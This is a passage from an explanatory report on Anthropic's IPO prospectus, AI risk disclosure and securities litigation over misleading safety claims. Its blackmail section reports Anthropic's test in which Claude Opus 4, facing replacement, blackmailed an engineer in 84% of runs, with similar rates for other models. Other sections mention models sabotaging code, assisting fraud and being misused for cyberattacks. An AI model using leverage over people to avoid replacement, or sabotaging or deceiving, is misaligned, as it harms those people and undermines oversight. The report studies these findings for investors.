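The warnings about misuse are more concrete. Anthropic says that attackers may get around the software that blocks dangerous requests, that the software may go out of date, and that someone could switch it off by accident. Anthropic checks some customers' identities more carefully than others, depending on how they reach the models. It cites a September 2025 case in which it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets, succeeding against a few, according to NDTV Profit's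 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Harm to people as a cost to the business

SEC rules require companies to disclose risks to the investment, so Anthropic explains most of these dangers by how they could hurt its business. If its models develop faster than its safeguards, for instance, the company could face accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Anthropic also says a serious accident with any developer's model could bring a public backlash and strict rules for all developers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

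Some of the costs would come from lawsuits. Customers might sue over damage done by an AI agent even if they had set it up and supervised it themselves. Anthropic mentions bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances among the possible harms. It tries to limit its liability in its terms of use, but concedes that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. Courts have also not settled how legal rules written for human decisions apply to software that acts on its own.

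Anthropic doubts that insurers have the money to cover a catastrophe or the expertise to price the risk. It calls the market for AI insurance young and still changing, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

### The missing probability

Anthropic gives no probability for its existential warning, though its leaders have given estimates elsewhere. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He meant outcomes such as destabilized societies, severe misuse or a threat to human existence. Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, a narrower outcome. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%.

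Numbers like these could make a large difference to a valuation. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over 20 years. A total chance of 25% then works out at 1.43% a year, and a total chance of 10% at 0.53% a year. The company in the earlier valuation example was worth profit ÷ 0.04, or 25 times profit, without such a risk. If the yearly risk of losing everything continues indefinitely, it is worth:

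- at 0.53% a year, profit ÷ 0.0453, or about 22.1 times profit
- at 1.43% a year, profit ÷ 0.0543, or about 18.4 times profit

The company is worth about 12% less under the lower estimate and about 26% less under the higher one. For a company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion, the two valuations differ by more than $200 billion.

The calculation makes sense only for disasters that people survive but the company does not, since extinction would affect every investment equally. Amodei was also talking about AI in general, and much of the danger he had in mind could come from other developers.

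Anthropic has good reasons not to publish a figure for catastrophic risk. No SEC rule requires one, its own experts would probably disagree, and readers might mistake a rough guess for a measurement. But it could still explain what its estimate depends on, such as which abilities would make a model much more dangerous.

### Safety spending and the decision to stop

Anthropic did not say how much it spends on safety in its September draft prospectus. It described the work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Elsewhere, it reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure covers too short a period to show a trend, and it excludes salaries. Yearly figures for safety's share of computing power and salaries would let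 investors see whether safety was keeping up with the rest of the company.

Investors also cannot tell what would make Anthropic stop. The company says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary, without saying which test result would delay a release or for how long.

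Investors can see more clearly what a delay would cost. The version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

That ratio will fall if sales keep growing, and Anthropic reports that third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier. But customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of the computing costs are fixed. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a steady stream of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". A long pause would therefore reduce its revenue much faster than its costs.

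### A blackmail test and the warning about it

Anthropic gives much more detail in its technical reports, including the safety report, called a system card, that it publishes with each major model. The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it tried to blackmail the engineer, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

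In a later paper, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test on other companies' models and found the same problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, so the results were also relevant to anyone who later bought shares in Alphabet or SpaceX.

Anthropic warns investors that behaviour "resembling blackmail" could occur, but it does not give the 84% figure, name the model or say that the test setting was artificial. The figure alone could mislead investors as badly as the vague warning does, since a model that blackmails a fictional engineer in a contrived test may never do so in ordinary use. Investors would have learned much more from two sentences about the test.

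Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic says the behaviour has already occurred. According to IBTimes UK, the company is describing advanced future systems and does not allege that Claude acts this way now. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites other reports that some models have already shown self-preserving behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points to Anthropic's controlled tests, in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

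If what Anthropic warns about has already happened, the warning could be a half-truth, like Matrixx's warning about lawsuits. But Anthropic would have a reasonable defence. The blackmail took place in a test, and the company published the result more than a year before the prospectus, so investors already had access to it. That defence would not work for an unpublished finding.

Anthropic also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as a real example of models acting on their own with unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

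### What the large technology companies say

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had been warning investors about AI for several years before Anthropic listed, but in much milder terms than Anthropic later did. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet listed harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination and weak cybersecurity among the risks of its AI work, and added that some uses of AI may have broad effects on society. Meta's report for the same year covered misinformation, bias and activities that threaten people's safety. In its report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft warned that poor AI practices by Microsoft or other companies could harm individuals, customers or society.

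| Company and filing | Broadest AI harm in these warnings | Connected to its own AI? | Probability given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 prospectus | Catastrophic or existential risk to humanity | Partly; the existential warning is about advanced AI in general | No |
| Alphabet, 2024 annual report | Broad effects on society | Partly; the specific risks are its own, the social effects those of AI in general | No |
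| Meta, 2024 annual report | Threats to people's safety | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 annual report | Harm to society | Yes, and to other companies' AI | No |

Alphabet's annual report refers only in general terms to AI's effects on society, but this milder language does not mean that the technology is safer. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has a published safety framework that covers models capable of severe harm, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its researchers plan for those dangers in detail.

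Materiality explains part of the difference. Most of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so their lawyers can more easily treat AI as one risk among many. SpaceX likewise had to cover rockets, satellites and AI in its 38 pages. So investors may read less about a dangerous model if its developer belongs to a larger company, even though the danger to outsiders is the same.

### How common AI warnings have become

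AI risk factors have spread quickly to companies that only use the technology. The Conference Board, a business research group, examined the annual reports of large US companies in the S&P 500 index for *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025). It found that 72% disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation, which 38% of companies mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity.

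In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. They found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks. Many warnings were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

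Investors can't learn from either study how dangerous the most advanced models are, because nearly all the companies studied are customers of AI developers. A bank that warns of biased loan decisions and a developer that warns of losing control of a model both count as disclosing an AI risk. AI warnings have also rapidly become more common, so investors learn less from the presence of one and have to look at the details.

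### Do investors learn anything from risk factors?

The SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports in 2005. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), by John Campbell and colleagues, counted words associated with different kinds of risk, such as debt, lawsuits and tax. Companies that faced greater risks wrote more about them, and a company especially exposed to one kind devoted more of its text to it. The disclosures had more substance than the standard phrases many people had expected from lawyers.

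Investors seemed to use the information. Companies that disclosed more risk than would be expected from their circumstances had more volatile share prices afterwards. The disclosures also reduced the advantage that better-informed investors had over others.

Specific warnings appear to be more useful to investors than general ones. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies included details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money in their risk disclosures. The market reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, and financial analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. By this measure, Anthropic's passage about the Chinese hacking group should help investors more than its passage about humanity.

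Investors can also overlook important warnings. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Most companies reuse most of their text, so a change often means something has happened. Share prices barely moved when a changed report came out, but over the following months those companies' shares did worse than shares in companies that had not changed their text.

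An investor could in theory have profited by buying shares in companies whose filings changed little and betting against those whose filings changed a lot. Based on changes in the risk factors alone, this strategy would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than its risk would explain, before trading costs. The filings were public, but many investors had apparently not compared them.

One of the paper's examples is Baxter, a medical equipment maker. In its annual report in early 2010, Baxter changed what it wrote about its infusion pumps and their regulator, and its share price hardly moved. The price fell sharply that spring, once the regulator's action against the pumps became widely known.

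Anthropic has no earlier annual report for comparison, but it has revised its prospectus several times. Rijo reports that the 2 November version added text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before trading began. If the company's first annual report drops or strengthens the admission about measuring alignment, investors could learn more from that change than from the rest of the section.

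This research mostly covers ordinary business risks, which are common enough to appear in share prices and accounts. Researchers can check whether companies that warned about lawsuits later faced more of them, but they cannot yet do the same for AI catastrophes. Evidence that investors learn from risk factors in general therefore does not establish that they learn much from risk factors about AI catastrophes.

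### Information or legal protection

A clear warning makes a company harder to sue if the danger later occurs, so lawyers have a reason to list every risk. Before the prospectus became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the existential warning largely as a drafting problem for Anthropic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Much of Anthropic's section fits this description, since a company can gain legal protection from a broad list without saying which dangers worry it most.

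Fear of lawsuits can improve risk warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared companies' warnings before and after risk factors became compulsory in annual reports. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more, updated their text more often and wrote more readably. Other companies caught up after the rule took effect. A warning written to protect a company can still inform its shareholders, especially if vague language would not protect the company.

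Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Boston 25 News that the rules make companies explain their risks clearly enough for people to decide whether to invest. That is partly true of Anthropic. It tells buyers three things that could make it less attractive: it may lose the ability to measure its models' alignment, those models help with its safety research, and insurance may not cover a disaster.

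David Hsu, a professor at Wharton, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He considers this a governance problem with possible consequences for society, not an ordinary technology risk. Better disclosure would not answer his objection, because investors who fully understood the danger could still finance the race.

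thezvi criticizes the disclosure itself. In its reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine technical matter, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The company wants to claim a great mission, the newsletter argues, while sounding as normal as possible.

The wording supports part of this criticism. The passage on existential risk raises the possibility of AI systems being "misused, replicated, weaponized" without saying who might do this or which developer might have built them. But Anthropic does write about "our models" when it discusses hidden objectives, flawed research and dangerous actions. thezvi's point about the lack of emphasis is stronger, since readers have to connect warnings spread over 93 pages to see how one failure could lead to another.

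Anthropic says it exists partly to reduce these dangers. Its founders told prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and they present the listing as a step towards making AI safer. Unusually, the company also warns investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

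Anthropic also says it expects the market to reward safe and reliable AI. If the market does, safety will often be profitable, and customers may well pay more for a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. But Anthropic calls the returns on its safety spending uncertain, and it cannot promise that its competitors will take similar precautions. It gives investors no evidence that the market will pay for work that mainly protects outsiders from a rare disaster.

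## Lawsuits and enforcement over misleading safety statements

Investors and the SEC can both sue a company that misrepresents its safety work, and they have done so after fatal accidents at mining, oil and aircraft companies. Liability in these cases depends on deception, so a company that described terrible risks honestly would probably not be held liable in such a case.

### From a safety failure to a securities case

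Suppose a listed developer tells investors that its staff approve every action its AI agents take outside the company's network, but managers switched off the approvals months ago to save time. An agent then deletes patient records at a hospital, a newspaper reveals that the approvals had been switched off, and the shares fall from $100 to $80.

Investors who bought shares while the approvals were off could sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5. They would have to show that:

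1. The company said something material that was false or misleading.
2. Its executives knew this or were reckless about it. Under a 1995 law, investors must set out facts that point strongly to such a state of mind before they can demand the company's internal documents.
3. They relied on the statement. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume this, on the theory that the market price reflects what companies say in public.
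4. The shares lost value because the truth came out.
5. The loss was of a certain size. If $5 of the $20 fall came from a bad day for the whole market, the damages are at most $15 a share.

The fourth requirement means that private investors have no case until the truth comes out and moves the share price. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying too much for a share is not in itself a loss. If the managers quietly restored the approvals before anything went wrong, nobody could recover anything, even though the hospital had been in danger for months and investors had been deceived. The same would be true if the newspaper published its story and the share price did not move.

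The SEC does not have to prove that investors lost money, so it could act before a danger has hurt anyone. But it first has to find out about the danger, and a disaster often prompts the investigation.

Time limits are another obstacle. Investors must bring a fraud suit within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the violation. If a developer lied about its safeguards in 2027 and a catastrophe came in 2033, investors would be too late to sue.

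### Assurances too vague to be false

Courts often dismiss claims based on statements such as "safety is our priority" because they consider them puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Statements that can be checked are riskier for the company. For example, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is false if the company skipped a model.

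In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that wrote "we believe this model is safe to release" could similarly mislead investors if it did not disclose that its own testers had objected.

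These rules reward vagueness because a developer that publishes exact commitments, with numbers and dates, gives investors more to sue over than one that publishes slogans, even if the first developer's safety work is better.

### Four industrial disasters

| Company | What it told investors | What happened | Securities payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Safety came first, and its injury rate was better than the industry's | Explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, April 2010; 29 deaths | $265 million to investors |
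| BP | Its ruptured well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day | Deepwater Horizon explosion and spill, April 2010; 11 deaths | $525 million to the SEC; $175 million to investors |
| Boeing | The 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019; 346 deaths | $200 million to the SEC, plus $1 million from its former chief executive |
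| Vale | Its dams met the "strictest international practices" and were all certified stable | Collapse of a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, January 2019; 270 deaths | $55.9 million to the SEC |

Massey's investors said the company had published injury rates that were too low, so their suit rested on more than a slogan. A federal judge let it go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled. Criminal charges were harder to prove. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of lying to investors and the SEC.

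The SEC's cases against BP and Boeing were about statements made after people had died. BP said oil was flowing at 5,000 barrels a day when it had internal estimates as high as 146,000. Government scientists later put the flow at more than ten times what BP had said publicly. The SEC did not need to decide whether BP had drilled the well carefully.

Boeing published its reassurance about a month after the first crash. According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that one of the plane's flight-control functions posed a safety problem, and engineers had begun to redesign it. The second crash came less than four months later. An honest statement might have given airlines and regulators a reason to ground the plane before then, so in this case investors and passengers needed the same information.

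The SEC's case against Vale is the closest match to a case against an AI company for hiding a safety shortfall. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits of its dams for years and then used the results to reassure investors. But it did not sue until 2022, three years after one of the dams collapsed.

Investors who bought BP shares before the explosion tried to sue as a group, saying the company had exaggerated its safety improvements. They wanted to recover the whole fall in the share price. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a group on that basis, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

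That ruling matters for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion hides a fact that raises its chance of ruin in the coming year by one percentage point. Buyers of its shares overpay by about 1%, or $15 billion across the whole company. If the disaster then happens, shareholders lose $1.5 trillion. Damages limited to the overpayment would cover a hundredth of that loss, and if a court awarded the full amount, the company would have nothing left to pay it.

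The payments in the table are also small compared with the losses from the disasters. BP put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion, so the $700 million it paid in these two securities cases was roughly 1% of that. The $55.9 million that Vale paid was about 1.4% of the $4 billion in market value that the SEC said the collapse had wiped out. None of this money compensated the families of the dead, who had to bring separate claims. When a company pays investors for past deception, much of the cost falls on its current shareholders, including some who never heard the false statement.

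### When a warning protects the company

Companies can defend themselves by pointing to their own warnings. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by people who had bought bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus said Trump's partnership believed it could repay the debt, but also explained in detail why the casino might fail. The court held that specific warnings like these can keep an optimistic prediction from misleading investors, a rule lawyers call "bespeaks caution".

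Congress wrote a similar protection, called a safe harbour, into the 1995 law. Investors generally cannot sue over a forecast if the company identified it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover the forecasts that SpaceX and Anthropic made in their prospectuses. For those forecasts, the companies would have to rely on the older rule from the courts. Forecasts in their later reports and calls with investors can qualify for the safe harbour.

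Neither protection covers a statement about the present. A risk factor can count as such a statement if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility, as Matrixx's warning about lawsuits did. In March 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network for about three years. Investors who later sued alleged that staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California allowed the suit to proceed in *In re Alphabet* (2021), and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

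The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that readers understand risk factors to be about the future, and that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it wrote the warning. The court rejected both arguments. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Another appeals court has been more willing to read risk factors as statements only about the future, so the outcome may depend on where investors sue. The SEC had separately collected $100 million from Facebook over the same kind of warning.

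Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by IBTimes Australia, says that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", although the models had already broken into three organizations. Anthropic could defend this wording, as with the blackmail test, by saying that it had already published the facts. Alphabet could not use that defence because it had kept its flaw secret.

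### Strict liability for the prospectus

Investors who can sue under Section 11 don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable for any material error in its prospectus, even an innocent one. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriting banks, and each had a financial reason to ask whether the prospectus's claims about safety testing were true.

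Section 11 is weaker once the shares have done well. Damages start from the price the investor paid, but only up to the offer price, which for Anthropic was $83. If the shares stood at $58 when investors sued, the most they could claim would be:

($83 − $58) × 980 million shares = $24.5 billion

The company could reduce this sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Someone who bought at $120 and saw the price drop to $90 would get nothing under Section 11, because $90 is still above the offer price. Anthropic's shares were trading at about $120 in early December, so at that point the company would have owed no Section 11 damages even for a serious error in its prospectus.

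Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling their own. No one can sue under Section 11 more than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, that deadline falls in November 2029.

Strict liability encourages lawyers and SEC staff to remove claims that a company can't support. National Law Review's *What Anthropic’s Seven S-1 Drafts Show* compares the versions that Anthropic filed. For example, the company replaced a measure of revenue per employee based on its current pace of sales with one based on past results. The author attributes such changes to comments from SEC staff, though the comments were not yet public. The edits discussed in the article concern growth and customers, which SEC staff can check against the accounts. They can't check a claim about alignment that way.

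### The directors' duty to watch for danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. The suit is usually derivative, meaning shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders don't need to show that anyone made a false statement.

The duty comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose staff allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Carelessness alone does not make them liable. The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

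For two decades, almost all such suits failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed over Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, although managers had received reports of contamination. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers talked to the board about operations. The court held that this was not enough for a danger so central to an ice cream company.

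Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge found they had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and did not respond properly to the first crash. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. Unlike the SEC's fine, the settlement also changed how Boeing handled safety information, by requiring it to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

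An AI developer's board could hardly claim that dangerous models are a side issue. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee makes it hard to argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety. But its papers would show which warnings the directors received, and shareholders could use them as evidence if the directors ignored a clear one.

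Delaware judges have mostly applied the Caremark duty to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders said the directors had supervised cybersecurity poorly, but the company had not broken any law that required better protection. Training a very dangerous model may also be legal. State laws on AI safety could strengthen suits against AI companies' directors, because a board that knowingly let its company break one would have a much weaker defense.

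SpaceX's directors are subject to Texas law instead. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of the company, up to 3%. SpaceX sold its shares at a $1.77 trillion valuation, which would make a 3% stake worth about $53 billion.

### AI cases so far

The SEC has mostly pursued companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The agency brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two were against trading schemes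 that the SEC says were simply scams, one of which advertised AI signals with 98% accuracy. The third was against GenesisAI, a start-up that had made up a customer waiting list.

Private suits are more common. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Cornerstone Research, which counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Most accuse companies of overstating what their AI can do or hiding what it costs. Judges have dismissed many of them, including suits against UiPath, GitLab and TELUS International.

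It's unclear whether AI securities suits survive motions to dismiss more often than others. Mondaq's *2024 AI Securities Litigation Trends* says that AI class actions between 2020 and 2023 were 30% to 50% less likely than other securities suits to end on a motion to dismiss. Legal 500 reports that dismissals rose as judges became familiar with the subject, but says too few cases have finished to support either view.

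A few suits concern physical safety. Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, asked a court in April 2026 to approve a $15 million settlement with investors who said it had overstated how well the scanners worked. In August 2025, shareholders sued Tesla over its claims about self-driving cars. They said that the company's first public robotaxi trial exposed dangerous driving and that its shares fell 6.1% over two trading days. In both cases the alleged danger came from a product the company sold, so a safety failure directly threatened sales.

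None of the suits that Legal 500 describes is about catastrophic risk, partly because Anthropic had no public shareholders until November 2026 and OpenAI still has none.

On 12 November, a week before Anthropic listed, a coalition of nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court to block their development of AI models. Unlike shareholders, these plaintiffs do not need a fall in the share price to sue. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes how the complaint uses executives' warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. A frank warning can therefore protect a developer from its shareholders but help outsiders who sue it, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep warnings mild.

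### The OpenAI whistleblower complaint

Employees are often the first people outside senior management to know that a safety statement is false. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment and exit agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities.

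An SEC rule forbids any attempt to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. It applies to private companies too, and the SEC had enforced it against one the year before. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed terms barring departing staff from criticizing the company. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it is hard to know how far the agency pursued the complaint.

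The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, which gives people a strong incentive to report companies that lie to investors. But an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has no securities violation to report if the company has told investors nothing false about it, and so can expect no reward.

### What the SEC is looking for now

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, said in an interview on 30 October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. If companies fail to disclose material information, "then enforcement will be present", he said, according to Reuters' *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. Technology shares had fallen that week on worries about spending and circular deals, in which AI companies invest in their own customers.

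Law firms read Woodcock's remarks as a warning about financial disclosures. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to explain their spending commitments and their path to profit. In a speech in September, Woodcock had described a "back to basics" programme and announced a new unit for accounting fraud, according to Sher Tremonte's *Fall 2026 Update on SEC and CFTC Enforcement* (2026). The SEC has also been bringing cases over fraud committed before public offerings. A developer that lied about its safety tests to sell shares would fit this last category, but Woodcock's reported comments do not mention safety testing.

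### Arbitration instead of court

All of these investor suits depend on access to a court, and most on class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. For decades, the SEC discouraged companies from making shareholders use private arbitration instead. A company cannot sell shares until its registration statement takes effect, and SEC staff could refuse to speed up that date if the company's rules required arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer refuse for that reason, and it left the courts to decide whether any particular clause is valid.

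SpaceX was the first major company to use this freedom. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*. If that court issues a final ruling that it cannot hear a claim, the shareholder must go to arbitration. A Section 11 suit would normally stay in the Texas court. Rule 10b-5 suits would go to arbitration because only federal courts can hear them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*.

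The bylaws also ban class actions in both places, which may matter more than the arbitration requirement. An investor who bought 100 SpaceX shares at $135 and lost 20% when a lie about safety came out would lose $2,700, far less than the cost of hiring an expert to prove it. In a class action, thousands of investors could share that cost, but on her own she would almost certainly give up. A pension fund that lost $50 million could still afford to sue, but a company has less to fear if it faces only its largest shareholders. Arbitration is also usually private, so emails about a skipped safety test might never become public.

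SpaceX's bylaws may not give it all the protection it wants. Lawyers interviewed in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expect investors to challenge the bylaws, and think the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. SpaceX also cannot end them all with one settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Courts have often upheld class-action bans inside arbitration agreements, but they have said little about a ban that also applies in court. They will also have to decide whether buying a share counts as agreeing to the company's bylaws. The SEC can still sue SpaceX regardless of the bylaws.

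Anthropic probably has no clause requiring shareholders to arbitrate federal securities claims. Coverage of its listing has not reported one, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, changed its corporate law in 2025 in a way that most lawyers think rules out such clauses. Two Freshfields lawyers disagree, arguing in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) that the statute never mentions arbitration and so does not forbid it. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, replies in *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* that this reading ignores the legislature's own summary of the law.

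Some large investors had lobbied for this outcome. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), Kyle Seeley of the New York State Common Retirement Fund said in June that avoiding Texas would address many of their concerns about the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings. According to Mondaq, Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, has said it may oppose directors of newly listed companies that require arbitration.

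Delaware could still change its position. In *The Past, Present, and Likely Future of Shareholder Arbitration* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Manesh expects the state's law on federal securities claims to end up reflecting market preferences. If Delaware did allow arbitration clauses, Anthropic's public shareholders could not block one by themselves, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

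## How share prices respond when companies harm others

Private investors cannot win a fraud suit unless the truth has moved the share price. A fall in the price also penalizes shareholders immediately, including managers paid partly in shares, and needs no court's approval. If share prices fell far enough whenever a company endangered other people, companies would have a financial reason to be careful even where the law was weak.

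Economists have found that share prices drop sharply when a company cheats its customers or investors. When a company harms people who neither buy from it nor invest in it, the drop is usually smaller, and the expected fines often account for all of it.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a change in a share price is due to a particular piece of news. The basic formula is:

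abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return is what the share would probably have done without the news. Most researchers estimate it from the share's past relationship with the whole market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return apart from market movements, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) estimated both for British companies from the 260 trading days ending two days before each announcement.

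Suppose a developer worth $100 billion admits that its AI agents deleted customers' files. Its shares fall 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. If α is 0.02% and β is 1.2, then:

- expected return: 0.02% + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.18%
- abnormal return: −4% − (−1.18%) = −2.82%

The news therefore cost shareholders about $2.8 billion, if nothing else moved the company's share price that day. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over two or three days, to include the effects of leaks and slow reactions, and then average the totals over many companies so that the effects of unrelated news mostly cancel out.

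Choosing which date to study is often the hardest part of measuring the response. In the United States, a scandal can emerge over several years through press rumours, an investigation, charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. Each development changes what investors expect, so the fall in the share price on any one day is only part of the total loss.

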